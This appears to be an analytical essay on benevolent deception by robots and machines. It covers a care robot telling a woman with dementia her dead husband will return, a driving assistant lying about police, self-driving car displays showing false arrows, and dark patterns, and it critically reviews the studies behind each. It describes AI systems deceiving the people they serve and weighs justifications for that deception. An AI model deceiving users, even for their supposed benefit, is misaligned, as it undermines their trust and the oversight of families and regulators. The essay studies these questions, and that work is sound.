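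The robot could avoid the question, for example by offering to play some music. This works if Maria asked mainly because she was bored or restless. If she really wants Steven, she may notice that she didn't get an answer and ask again, more anxiously. Evasion also leaves her false belief in place. *RoboLeaks*, a 2025 proposal by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues for robots whose lies are easier to spot, cites Chisholm and Feehan's distinction between causing a false belief and allowing one to continue. Playing music does only the second, whereas saying "He will be home soon" gives Maria a new false belief, that Steven is on his way.

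A third possibility is for the robot to go along with Maria's belief. Some dementia carers use an approach called validation, in which they respond to the feeling behind a question instead of correcting the facts. The robot might say that she must be missing Steven and ask how they met. This is not false, and it lets her talk about him. But asking what she would like to cook for him tonight implies that he is coming, and she could reasonably feel deceived if she understood what the robot was doing.

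The lie is the quickest way to calm her, and it needs the least skill. Its weakness is the word "soon". If Maria still remembers the answer an hour later, she may refuse to eat until Steven arrives or worry that he has had an accident. She may also catch the robot out. Suppose that each time it lies there is a 2% chance that she later realises, because a visitor mentions the funeral or she has a clearer hour. If she asks five times a day and the occasions are independent, the probability that she catches at least one lie in a 30-day month is

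$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 0.95$$

The 2% figure is invented, and she may also forget the discovery. But a robot's answer to a repeated question is a standing policy, and a lie that would be safe to tell once can be risky when told every time.

A robot also has less excuse for lying than a tired carer. A carer who has already talked about Steven four times since breakfast may lie because she can't face a fifth conversation. A robot doesn't get tired, so it can ask how the couple met every time. In Rosero and colleagues' story, readers learn that Maria will ask again if the robot ignores her and that calling her doctor every time isn't feasible. The story doesn't mention the option of talking to her about Steven, which makes the lie look more necessary.

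In the story, Maria's robot does avoid long conversations for a reason. It keeps its answers short so that she won't mistake it for her doctor or a relative. According to a review of deceptive robots by Esposito and colleagues, Sætra calls this mistake "full deception", in which a person completely believes that a robot is something other than a machine. In "partial deception", the person knows it is a machine but reacts as if it were alive. A robot that reminisced with Maria every afternoon might leave her thinking it was her sister, even if it never said anything false about Steven.

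### The bus stop as a precedent

Care staff were deceiving people with dementia long before anyone proposed that robots should do it. The false bus stop in Düsseldorf, which Pacific Standard calls a "honey trap", is closest to going along with what the person already believes. A patient's urge to leave may pass while she waits there, so staff may not need to lie when they invite her back in.

The bus stop is easier to justify than the robot's answer. A confused person who wanders into a city can get lost or walk into traffic, while Maria is safe at home and the lie protects her only from distress. The stop also brings someone to the person waiting there. The robot's lie could keep people away from Maria, because once she is quiet nobody has a reason to come and check on her.

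Pacific Standard gives no figures for how many patients waited at the stop, how many walked past it or how they felt when no bus came. Its story does not prove that deceiving people with dementia works, though it is persuasive and the idea looks sensible.

Staff and police benefit from the bus stop too. *RoboLeaks* summarises a classification by Erat and Gneezy that separates "altruistic white lies", which help the hearer at some cost to the liar, from "Pareto white lies", which help both. Most lies in a care home are probably Pareto white lies, because a calm resident needs less attention. That doesn't make them wrong, but a short-staffed home has a reason to overestimate how kind its lies are.

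### What bystanders thought of three deceptions

Rosero and colleagues recruited 507 people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed answers from 498. Participants were 37 years old on average and had little experience with robots. Each read one of three short stories that the researchers wrote to match Danaher's three kinds of deception.

Maria's story involved a lie about the world. In the story about feigned feelings, researchers put a robot in a home goods shop to see how the staff get on with it. While helping an employee called Anita carry a large couch, the robot says that it will be sore tomorrow and that they don't get paid enough. It can't feel anything, but Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead. In the story about a concealed ability, a traveller called Alex rents a house in an area where there have been recent robberies.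 A robot housekeeper cleans the house and, without Alex's knowledge, records video, including while Alex is there.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100. They also said whether its behaviour was deceptive, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| | Lie about Steven | Feigned soreness | Hidden recording |
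|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 166 | 161 |
| Average approval | 22.7 | −39.3 | −74.6 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 93 | 92 | 117 |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 98 | 45 | 38 |
| Said it was not justifiable | 10 | 38 | 58 |
| Said nobody but the robot deceived | 132 | 123 | 32 |

(The groups add up to 496 rather than 498, and some percentages in the paper don't match its counts, so the counts are the safer figures.)

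People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness. They could evidently consider something deceptive and still accept it.

However, approval of the lie was mild and far from unanimous. Ratings averaged 22.7 on a scale from −100 to 100, with a standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied, of 59.4 points. A spread that wide around that average is possible only if at least 9% of people disapproved, and the real share was probably a good deal higher.

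People commonly justified the lie as preventing harm (64 people) or sparing Maria's feelings (34). One called lying "the least bad option". For the hidden camera, 23 people suggested security against robbery or other wrongdoing, and 15 thought the owner might be checking how well the robot cleaned. For the feigned soreness, 44 of the 45 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. The question "How would you justify what the robot did?" invites people to supply a defence whether or not they believe it, so the number who refused to justify the behaviour may be more revealing. That number was lowest for Maria's robot.

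Some of the answers about who else was deceptive are odd. In the camera story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In Maria's story, only 36 named a programmer or developer and four named her family or whoever had supplied the robot, although somebody must have decided how it would answer questions about the dead. In the shop, 17 people accused Anita or her co-workers, and just one accused the researchers who had put the robot there. By contrast, Esposito and colleagues argue in their review that a robot is only an instrument of deception and that its developers bear all the responsibility.

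Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure whether feigned feelings are deceptive, since scholars such as Turkle and Damiano disagree about it, but this didn't happen. Thirty-eight people were unsure about the robot's soreness, the same number as for the lie to Maria, and 32 were unsure about the camera.

Some participants may have been judging something other than the intended behaviour. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants what they had been thinking about, 110 people in Maria's group explicitly named the lie, 97 in Alex's group named the recording and 120 in Anita's group named the expressions of pain. Depending on the group, 28% to 40% of participants did not explicitly name the intended behaviour.

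### Why the lie did better than the camera

Rosero and colleagues think readers saw Maria's robot as following a familiar human rule about white lies. They suggest that the camera felt like what Danaher calls betrayal, because a housekeeper that secretly films the guests is working for someone else. On this explanation, the most important factor is whom the deception serves. The lie is at least intended to help Maria, while the recording serves the owner.

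Whether each person could act on the truth probably matters too. Knowing about the camera would let Alex cover it, undress in another room or complain to the rental company, whereas Maria could do nothing with the news that Steven was dead and would soon forget it. For the same reason, hiding a fault from a film viewer was easier to defend than hiding one from someone whose backups had failed.

Neither explanation has much to do with the difference between external and hidden states. The three stories also differ in setting, victim, motive and harm, so the survey can't show that people mind one kind of deception more than another. Suppose Maria's robot told her a nurse was on duty all night when the agency had cut the night shift to save money. Most people would presumably condemn this lie about the world. Now suppose the robot could detect falls and call an ambulance, but hid this ability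 from Maria because thinking about falling frightens her. Many people might approve. A better survey would vary the kind of deception and the beneficiary separately.

The feigned soreness has a similar problem. Another employee ended up carrying the couch because the robot complained, so readers may have objected to the robot avoiding work as much as to its pretending to be sore.

All of these answers come from bystanders. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) quotes Rosero as saying that stories like these provide "baseline findings" and that real or simulated encounters with robots are likely to reveal more. Esposito and colleagues excluded such surveys from their review and counted only studies that measured effects on the people a robot had deceived.

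A bystander's approval is weak evidence about whether the deceived person would accept the lie. A healthy 37-year-old reader imagines Maria's grief and wants to prevent it, but might still hate the idea of a robot lying to him in forty years. Rosero and colleagues didn't ask their participants what they would want for themselves. The older people in Shim and Arkin's pill-sorting experiment had at least met the robot, and they were lukewarm about robot deception. However, they may not have known that the robot had deceived some of them.

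Even widespread approval of the lie would not show whether it helps Maria. To find out, researchers would have to try the different answers with people who have dementia and record how long each person stayed calm, how soon they asked again and how they slept. Most people might approve of the lie even if asking how the couple met works better.

The Conversation's *If robots could lie, would we be OK with it* (2024) asks who decides what justifies a robot's lie, and whom the decision protects. In Maria's case, her family, her doctor or the company that sells the robot would likely decide. The company knows her least, but it will decide before the robot arrives unless it gives her family and doctor a setting to change.

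### When the lie comes out

Rogers, Webber and Howard's 2023 experiment on a lying driving assistant continued after participants discovered the lie. The 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory simulator imagined driving a friend to hospital in an emergency, with the friend's life depending on how quickly they got there. At the start, a robotic assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police.

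The robot then gave one of five replies. Three admitted the deception: a plain apology, an emotional one that begged for forgiveness, and one that explained the motive. In the third, the robot said it had expected the driver to be reckless because she was upset, and had thought deceiving her was the best way to slow her down. The fourth reply was only "I am sorry", with no mention of deception. In the fifth, the robot only announced that they had arrived, without apologising.

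None of the apologies fully restored people's trust. The bare "I am sorry" worked best, and among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that gave an explanation worked best. This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes that robots will admit to lying, because a driver who hears only "I am sorry" can assume that a sensor failed rather than that the robot lied.

Research on trust between people suggests why. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, note that the effect of an apology or a denial depends on whether the failure looks like one of competence or integrity. An accountant who files a tax return wrongly because she doesn't know the law has failed in competence, while one who does it on purpose has failed in integrity. People can expect the first accountant to learn, but an apology from the second confirms that she is willing to cheat them. Once the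 driving robot admitted that it had lied, people could no longer attribute its false statement to a faulty sensor and had reason to see the robot as dishonest.

The emotional apology is another deception, as Esposito and colleagues point out in their review, because the robot has no emotions. They class it as self-oriented because it serves the robot's standing with the driver. They class the original lie as neither helpful nor harmful to her, which seems too neutral. A robot that lies to keep an upset driver from crashing is trying to benefit her, even though she might have preferred to risk a speeding ticket to get her friend there sooner.

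Unlike these drivers, Maria may never work out that the robot lied, or may forget if she does. But her family will find out. A daughter who overhears "He will be home soon" may be grateful, and then begin to wonder about the robot's other reports. The robot in the story also monitors Maria's mood and vital signs. If it says that Maria had a comfortable night, her daughter needs to know that this is true. The company could protect the daughter's trust by telling her in advance which questions the robot will answer falsely, so that she doesn't find out by accident, and by recording each false answer.

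*RoboLeaks* suggests that robots that lie for people's benefit should show small, apparently involuntary signs of lying. In humans, such signs may include fidgeting, frequent blinking and a change in facial expression. Esposito and colleagues hope these signs would make the robots more transparent and limit the loss of trust. The paper describes a possible test, in which a robot helps students with a problem-solving game, but reports no results.

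These signs seem unlikely to help Maria. If she notices them, the lie won't comfort her, and if she doesn't, they haven't made the robot more transparent to her. Human signs of lying are also unreliable. The paper cites work by Levine in which only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly dependable, and even those became less informative over time. A robot that fidgets as if nervous is also feigning a state it lacks, so the proposed remedy for one deception adds another. A discreet light that only the daughter knew about would be simpler.

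A robot that uses a language model can compose its own replies. Its makers may only instruct it to keep Maria calm, without choosing a particular lie, and it could then tell her at ten o'clock that Steven is at work and at eleven that he has gone fishing. Such inventions give her more chances to notice a contradiction, and they are harder for a family to approve beforehand than one fixed sentence. Language models also make the honest alternative much more practical, since a robot that can hold a conversation can ask Maria about her wedding and follow up on what she says. Esposito and colleagues' review doesn't settle whether such robots would more often invent lies or hold honest conversations. They excluded language models without a body because they think a robot's physical presence changes how people perceive deception.

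### A robot that plays tricks

Thomas Aquinas separated helpful lies from lies told in fun and considered both pardonable, according to Pacific Standard. The lie to Maria is meant to be helpful. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) studied a deception meant to be fun. In a well-known street performance, a Turkish ice cream vendor holds out a cone on a long rod and pulls it away each time the customer reaches for it, before handing it over.

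Kim and colleagues built a robot arm that does something similar. It holds a 55-centimetre carbon-fibre rod with an imitation cone at the tip, and a sensor tracks the person's hand so that the arm can dodge it. Magnets hold the parts together, so they separate harmlessly if the rod hits someone. The researchers based the robot's five tricks on videos of real vendors. For example, it bounces the cone from side to side, or swings it away in a wide arc just before the person touches it.

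Ninety people provided usable data. Each received the cone once in the ordinary way and once with the tricks, in random order. The researchers told them the study was about robots handing things to people and didn't mention deception. The researchers also varied how long the tricks lasted, with the longest taking four times as long as the shortest.

People rated the deceptive handover higher for pleasure, engagement and challenge, and all three differences were large. They also rated the robot as more competent, but this effect was much smaller and wasn't statistically significant in any of the three duration groups alone. However, they rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and they felt less safe and less competent themselves. The length of the performance made no significant difference to these ratings, and getting the cone didn't make people feel safer.

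The researchers also asked people how much they would pay for an ice cream from the robot. Those who saw the longest performance offered an average of $9.87 after the tricks and $4.59 after the ordinary handover. But every group saw the same ordinary handover, and the groups' average offers for it ranged from $4.51 to $8.06. Because the answers varied so much, the result for the longest performance may be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues advise caution about it.

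Each false belief lasts only about a second, until the cone moves, and the joke is obvious to anyone who knows the routine. Someone who doesn't know it might trust the robot less because she thinks it is faulty or mocking her. The lower rating for reliability may also be accurate, since a robot that has just pulled the cone away five times is an unreliable way to get an ice cream. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people would trust the same robot less with a different job.

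Kim and colleagues think that playful deception suits entertainment, hospitality and shops, but that the resulting loss of trust would probably be unacceptable in healthcare. A care robot in someone's home may have to both entertain and provide care. If it playfully snatches a biscuit away from a person with dementia in the morning, she may not realise that the game has ended when it offers her medication in the afternoon.

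## Self-driving cars that misstate their intentions

Drivers at a junction often settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights. A self-driving car may have nobody at the wheel to do this, so some researchers propose an external human-machine interface (eHMI), an outside display that shows other people what the car is about to do. In *Should Benevolent Deception Be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2026) asked whether such a display should ever be wrong on purpose. They define benevolent deception as misleading statements intended to benefit both parties, here the other driver and the self-driving car.

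Unlike a care robot that misleads one person in her own home, a self-driving car shows its signals to strangers, who will see the same signals on other cars.

### The left turn as a game

In the paper's example, a driver is turning left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car, at traffic lights with no separate left-turn signal. The self-driving car can display a red arrow to mean it will go first, or a green arrow to mean it will give way.

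Liu and colleagues treat this encounter as a mathematical game in which each side either goes or gives way, and the payoff to each depends on what both do. The self-driving car moves first and the driver responds. The car's software has the car's real plan and predicts the driver's response from how both cars are moving. The driver sees only the car and its display, and Liu and colleagues assume that she believes the display.

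To estimate the payoffs, the researchers took 484 such encounters from aerial video of a Shanghai intersection and found the numbers that best explained what the drivers did. They treated the car going straight as if it were self-driving. If that car gives way, the payoffs to the turning driver are

$$U_{\text{go}} = 2.440 + 2.950a \qquad U_{\text{wait}} = 1.245 - 1.232a$$

where *a* is her acceleration at the start, which is negative if she is braking. A driver at a steady speed gets 2.44 from going and about 1.25 from waiting, so she goes. If she is already braking at 1 metre per second squared, going is worth −0.51 and waiting 2.48, so she waits. When the other car goes first, her payoffs also depend on how she must change speed to avoid a collision.

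Even an honest display can sometimes help. In 47 of the 484 encounters, the model predicted an outcome that did not have the highest total payoff, and a truthful signal could lead to a better one.

| Average payoff in the 47 encounters | No display | Honest display |
|---|---|---|
| Turning driver | 1.13 | 2.63 |
| Self-driving car | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| Both together | 2.67 | 4.39 |

Both averages rose, but both sides gained in only four of the 47 encounters. In 21, the driver gained 4.32 on average and the car lost 2.29. In the other 22, the car gained 2.43 on average and the driver lost 1.23. A signalling policy can therefore benefit both sides on average even though, in nearly every encounter, one side gains and the other loses. Later gains might make up for a driver's loss at one junction, but only if she meets enough of these cars.

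### When a false arrow would help

Liu and colleagues measured the success of false signals by safety instead of payoffs. They timed the gap between the first and second car passing the point where their paths cross, and treated gaps of less than three seconds as dangerous.

Suppose the self-driving car will go first and the driver will wait, but the car shows a false green arrow. She expects it to slow down and reach the crossing point later, so if she still prefers to wait, she has to brake harder to stay behind it. The car actually passes at its normal speed, which leaves a bigger gap. A false red arrow can also widen the gap when the driver is going to go first. She thinks the car won't slow down, so she crosses faster, and the car then gives way as planned.

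The deception therefore works only if the false arrow makes the driver do more firmly what she was already going to do, without changing who goes first. According to the model, this was possible in 40 of the 484 encounters (8.3%), with a false green arrow in 28 and a false red one in 12. In the dangerous encounters among these, the false green arrow raised the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds, and the false red arrow raised it from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds.

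If the prediction is wrong, a false green arrow is much more dangerous than a false red one. A driver who stops for a false red arrow loses a few seconds while both cars wait. But a driver who responds to a false green arrow by going, which is what a green arrow tells her to do, turns in front of a car that isn't giving way. On the payoffs above, a driver at a steady speed would do exactly that. (The paper's full calculation must involve more than those two payoffs, because it also finds that false green arrows can work when the turning car is speeding up.)

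The best version of the model predicted what happened in 83.3% of encounters, so it was wrong in about one in six. Its error rate in the 28 cases that matter could be lower, and a real car would presumably brake if the driver turned. Even so, the model seems far too unreliable to justify a deception that adds about a tenth of a second to the gap. The calculation also assumes that the self-driving car doesn't change how it drives, but the car could often widen the gap without deceiving anyone by adjusting its speed a little.

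The researchers also simulated two typical encounters, in which deception increased the gap from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds and from 2.8 to 3.9 seconds. However, they chose how the simulated driver would respond. In the first encounter, for example, they had her brake at 2.5 metres per second squared when deceived and 1.5 otherwise. The larger gap follows from that assumption, and testing the assumption would require real drivers.

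### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

Liu and colleagues tested 24 licensed drivers aged 21 to 27 in a virtual-reality driving simulator at Tongji University in Shanghai. After ten minutes of practice, each person turned left across the path of a self-driving car under three conditions: no display, a display that was always truthful, and a display that followed the model and could show a false arrow. The researchers warned only half of the drivers beforehand that the display might give false information.

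Among the 12 drivers without a warning, the average gap was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with the truthful display and 3.40 with the one that could deceive. Adding a truthful display therefore increased the gap by 0.47 seconds, and allowing deception added only another 0.13.

The paper emphasizes six of these drivers, whose average gap rose from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the other one. But if the averages weight each driver equally, the average gap for the remaining six must have fallen from about 3.62 seconds to 3.21. Chance is enough to explain why half of such a small group improved while the other half got worse.

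It is also unclear how much deception the experiment involved. The model recommended a false arrow in 8.3% of the filmed encounters and about 14% of the simulated ones. If the rate was similar in this experiment and each of the 12 drivers made one turn per condition, only one or two would have seen a false arrow.

After each condition, the drivers rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10.

| Average trust | Truthful display | Display that could deceive |
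|---|---|---|
| Drivers without a warning | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Drivers with a warning | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered trust by 3.1 points when the display was truthful and by 3.5 when it could deceive. Both drops are large compared with the spread of the answers, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 12 people in each group. Trust in the two displays differed by only 0.2 points without the warning and 0.6 with it. Liu and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to notice when a car deceives them, although the drivers may have been shown few false arrows.

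The two cars also took longer to get past the crossing point when the driver had received the warning, whichever display the car used. They even took longer than they did with no display. A display that people distrust can therefore slow traffic more than having no display, perhaps because people spend time wondering whether to believe it.

Safety did not suffer in the same way, which surprised the researchers. Drivers who had received the warning left larger gaps than the others when the display was truthful, and similar gaps when it could deceive. The warned drivers probably drove more cautiously because they did not know what the car would do. If so, distrust produced the wider gap that the false arrows were meant to create, but it also led to longer waits.

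### The cost to honest signals

The 5.17 is the most informative result for a policy of deception. These drivers used a display that never deceived them, but they trusted it much less because they had heard that it might. Drivers would be in much the same position if they learned that some self-driving cars show false arrows and then encountered one that doesn't. A company whose cars never showed false arrows would lose some of drivers' trust because of another company's deception.

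How many false signals it takes to make honest ones useless depends on how bad a mistake would be. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, model a similar encounter in which a driver gains 2 by pushing ahead instead of waiting if the self-driving car stops, and loses *r* if it goes. Pushing ahead is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the car goes is low enough:

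$$p < \frac{2}{2 + r}$$

Suppose that *r* is 98, because a crash is far worse than a short delay. The limit is then 2%. In Liu and colleagues' data, false green arrows could work in 28 of the 484 encounters. If self-driving cars used all of these opportunities, at least 5.8% of green arrows would be false, and more if the cars didn't show a green arrow in every encounter. A driver who knew this and judged by the arrow alone should never act on a green arrow, even an honest one. Real drivers would also watch whether the car was slowing down, but then the arrow would add little information.

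She couldn't correct for the deception the way she might for a speedometer that always reads high, because a false green arrow looks the same as a true one.

Peng and colleagues also work out how much trust a signal needs. In their model, a driver's trust is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how far a signal moves her from what she believed before. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and *r* is only 3, so she will wait if that chance reaches 40%. Even a signal that proved the car was going would raise her estimate only to

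$$(1 - \theta) \times 0.2 + \theta \times 1 = 0.2 + 0.8\theta$$

where *θ* is her trust. This reaches 40% when *θ* is 0.25. If she trusts the car less than that, no signal can persuade her to wait, however truthful it is.

People may also spread their distrust more widely when a machine is at fault. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, who generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. The failures were errors rather than lies, and they occurred in government services such as the allocation of benefits, so the result applies to cars only by analogy. Still, someone might blame other cars for one car's fault because the cars, unlike human drivers, may all run the same software.

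A car's display is also visible to everyone at the junction. If the car shows a false green arrow to make one driver brake harder, a pedestrian or cyclist may see it and step or ride into the car's path. The model has only two players, so it leaves these people out.

### What months of driving might change

The experiment measured trust over a few turns at one simulated junction, in young drivers who could not be hurt. It couldn't test what happens when people meet such cars every day for months, or when drivers who have never seen a false arrow hear about one. The drivers with lower trust had only been warned by a researcher, whereas people in the earlier experiment had caught a driving assistant lying about police. They were also told only that the display might be false, and a warning that explained the safety reason might have reduced their trust less.

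There is some evidence that self-driving cars lose influence over drivers with repetition, even without false displays. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), 45 people online and 10 in person drove a simulated vehicle near a self-driving car programmed to make them yield. They yielded at first, but over time they learned to ignore or avoid the car. A false arrow that initially widens the gap might therefore have no effect once drivers have seen it many times.

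Peng and colleagues propose a car that still influences other drivers, but does so openly. It signals by nudging forward, according to a rule that its makers announce in advance. In their main example, the car nudges every time it will go, and also about 22% of the time when it will stop. Because it usually stops, nearly half of all nudges come from a car that won't go. A driver who knows the rule can work this out, but the remaining risk that the car will go is enough to make her wait. In theory, she waits in about 38% of encounters, compared with 20% if the car nudged only when it was going to go.

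This counts as honest only if drivers know the rule, and probably few would read it. The researchers try to solve this by choosing a length of nudge that people would intuitively interpret in the same way, but they assumed what people's intuitions are and tested the method only on simulated drivers. When the software overestimated those drivers' trust, its nudges were too small to persuade them, and about 20% of crossings ended in a collision because both cars went. There were no collisions when the estimate was right. Even if the rule is announced, it is still dangerous for a car to plan around a response that the other driver may not give.

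Liu and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car should show its intentions early and truthfully, and write that their "aim is not to advocate the use of deception". They describe their findings as a theoretical exploration and call for larger datasets and tests with real vehicles, but they also say it is "quite urgent" to consider the need for benevolent deception.

A related paper with one of the same authors is more favourable to deception. In *Aligning with Human Values to Enhance Interaction*, Peng and Liu (2025) model lane changes in which the other driver's trust can rise or fall during the encounter. They report that deception improved efficiency in up to 59.4% of scenarios and safety in up to 52.7%, but that trust collapsed in up to 36.9% of drivers. They support its conditional use but call the collapse of trust a major ethical loophole. The percentages are the highest for each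 effect, so subtracting one from another would not give the net benefit. The net benefit would also depend on how drivers who lost trust treated the next self-driving car they met, even if its signals were honest.

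## Where benevolent deception ends and dark patterns begin

A self-driving car that shows a false arrow might prevent a collision. Many websites mislead people only to sell them more or to collect more of their data. Researchers call such designs dark patterns. A single product can contain both a dark pattern and a deception that its makers defend as kind. TurboTax's staged checks may calm a nervous customer, but *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company also hid a free tax-filing program that the US government had mandated for low-income people, to get them to use the paid one.

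Hiding the free program cost people money, and it is hard to see what they gained from it. The animation is harder to judge.

### How researchers define dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they "didn't mean to". Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from researchers, regulators and lawmakers and found little agreement. Eight mention the designer's intent. Four mention a benefit to the service and four others mention harm to users, so more than half mention neither benefit nor harm.

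Many dark patterns don't deceive anyone. When the recipe site delish.com asked visitors to sign up for a newsletter, the option to decline read "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight." The site was trying to embarrass people into signing up, but it hid nothing from them.

That example comes from *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018), which sorted 118 designs, mostly from social media, blogs and news sites, into five strategies. Gray later revised the list with other co-authors in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024), which combined 262 patterns from academic and official sources into about 65, again under five broad strategies. The examples below are from the 2018 collection.

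| Strategy | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | Stamps.com made customers phone during business hours to close an account |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | SportsDirect.com put an item in the basket that the shopper had not chosen |
| Interface interference | Makes some options more prominent than others | An installer showed its "custom" option in grey, as if it were unavailable |
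| Forced action | Demands an extra step before people can do what they want | Windows 10 would not shut down without installing a waiting update |
| Social engineering | Uses social pressure or a sense of urgency | A shop's countdown timer started again when it reached zero |

All five strategies steer people's choices. TurboTax's animation doesn't fit the list easily because it doesn't offer the customer a choice. Any effect on her decisions would come later, when she decides whether to reread her return and whether to pay.

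Researchers also disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Gray and colleagues' 2024 definition covers designs that impair people's ability to make free and informed choices "regardless of the designer's intent". Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, use intent to distinguish deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", poor designs that result from ignorance or inexperience, such as a link that reads "Click here!" with no indication of where it leads.

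The broader definition of dark patterns, which doesn't require intent, seems better for protecting users. A confusing cancellation page harms a customer just as much whether or not anyone planned the confusion, and regulators can rarely tell what a designer intended. Under this definition, a designer who misleads users for their own good also can't rely on her motive to exempt her design. Intent still matters for choosing a remedy, since a designer who made a mistake will probably correct it when users complain, while one who profits from the confusion has a reason not to.

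### Four accounts of what makes them wrong

Mathur and colleagues argue that these definitions rest on several objections, which they group under four headings. The most common objection, under individual welfare, is that the design benefits the company at the user's expense. For example, a shopper who thinks she has accepted a free trial may have signed up for a monthly fee. Users can also lose privacy, time or attention. It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring these losses, because people want different things and all marketing tries to influence what they want.

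A design can also reduce collective welfare by harming people who never use it. If shops keep falsely claiming that a product has nearly sold out, shoppers learn to ignore even true claims of this kind. Honest shops then lose sales, much as a truthful car display lost drivers' trust when researchers warned that it might be false. *The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation* (Di Porto and Egberts, 2024) argues that existing laws cannot deal with these wider harms.

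The third concern is that a design may undermine regulatory objectives. European privacy law requires companies to get people's consent for many uses of their data, and a cookie notice with a box already ticked undermines that requirement. Researchers can test this objection by checking a design against a written rule. But the objection doesn't explain why the rule is a good one, and it offers no guidance where lawmakers haven't made one.

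The remaining objection concerns individual autonomy, people's right to act on their own reasons. When a video site plays the next clip automatically, a viewer may enjoy what she watches and still spend an hour in a way she didn't choose. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is broad, since it can count a design as a dark pattern even if the outcome is good for the user. They also doubt that anyone makes decisions as freely and carefully as the ideal of autonomy assumes.

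Benevolent deception brings a person's welfare into conflict with their autonomy. Suppose a therapy robot shows a patient less force than she is exerting, and she recovers more movement in her hand as a result. The false display improved her welfare, but it violated her autonomy if she had decided how hard to press and the display secretly overrode that decision. Better results would not answer this objection, but her agreement beforehand might.

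### Four possible boundaries

One way to separate benevolent deception from dark patterns is to ask who benefits. In *How Deceptive Is Your Persuasive Design?*, Nodder proposes that a deceptive design is acceptable if it benefits the individual or society at least as much as it benefits the designer. This test works well for the discount clubs he describes. Shoppers who had just bought something online saw an offer of free shipping or money off their next purchase. Accepting it enrolled them in another company's club, which charged their card every month and gave them few if any benefits.

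Nodder's own example of an acceptable deception shows where the test fails. Amazon's page for his book often read "Only 9 left in stock." The message could be accurate, because Amazon keeps few copies and the publisher regularly sends more, but it encouraged shoppers to think the book was about to sell out. Nodder excuses the message because Amazon delivers cheap books within days, but those benefits come from the rest of the service, and shoppers would get them without the message.

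A fair comparison is between the deceptive design and an honest version of it. TurboTax could tell customers that it had checked their entries as they typed them and that it can't detect income they forgot to enter. Suppose that this message reassures 70 customers in 100, that the staged checks reassure 75, and that ten more customers pay $80 each after seeing the staged checks. The deception has then added five calmer customers and $800 in sales. The company can't count the other 70 as beneficiaries, because the honest message would have calmed them too. (These figures are invented.)

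This comparison clarifies cases with mixed motives but doesn't settle them, because someone still has to decide how much five people's peace of mind is worth and whether it was justified. The company is in the best position to run the comparison and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Nodder warns designers that they can easily deceive themselves about which kind of design they are making.

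Another possible boundary is whether the false belief changes a decision. The rippled progress bar made a wait feel shorter, but probably nobody acted differently as a result. A shopper who believes a false countdown timer, however, may buy at once instead of comparing prices. But the therapy robot also changes what people do, which is its whole purpose, so this test would rule it out along with the timer. The only acceptable deceptions would be those that did little more than improve someone's mood.

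The test can also be too lenient. In the story about a robot housekeeper that secretly filmed a guest, Alex, suppose Alex would have rented the house and behaved the same way even knowing about the camera. The false belief would not have changed any of Alex's decisions, but most people would presumably still think the owner had wronged Alex.

A designer could instead consider whether users would object if they found out about the deception. Gray and colleagues used this idea in 2018 when they described sneaking, which often leads people to do something they might object to if they knew about it. The test works well in simple cases. A shopper who discovers an extra item in her basket will want it removed, while most people seemed to enjoy being tricked by the ice cream robot.

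The test doesn't work for Maria, the woman with dementia whose robot tells her her dead husband will be home soon. To understand the lie, she would have to understand that Steven is dead, and then she would no longer be in the state of mind that prompted it. Her family can try to answer for her, or guess what she would have wanted before her illness. Nodder thinks the patients at the Düsseldorf bus stop would probably have agreed in advance, and he may be right, but they can no longer correct him if he is wrong.

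Even when people can answer, their silence may not mean they approve. Some people expect to still see personalised advertisements after opting out, so they might not complain about a privacy setting that did nothing.

The last boundary is whether the deception would still work if the designer told people about it. A shop would lose the extra sales from its countdown timer if it wrote "this timer will restart" underneath. By contrast, a therapist could tell patients that Brewer and colleagues' display is distorted, because the display still changed people's movements after a warning.

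A designer might need to keep a deception secret because disclosure could anger customers and drive them away, or because it could stop the deception from working. The lie to Maria would stop comforting her if the robot explained it, but that doesn't show that the lie is exploitative. The company can still tell her daughter, who can object and choose another robot.

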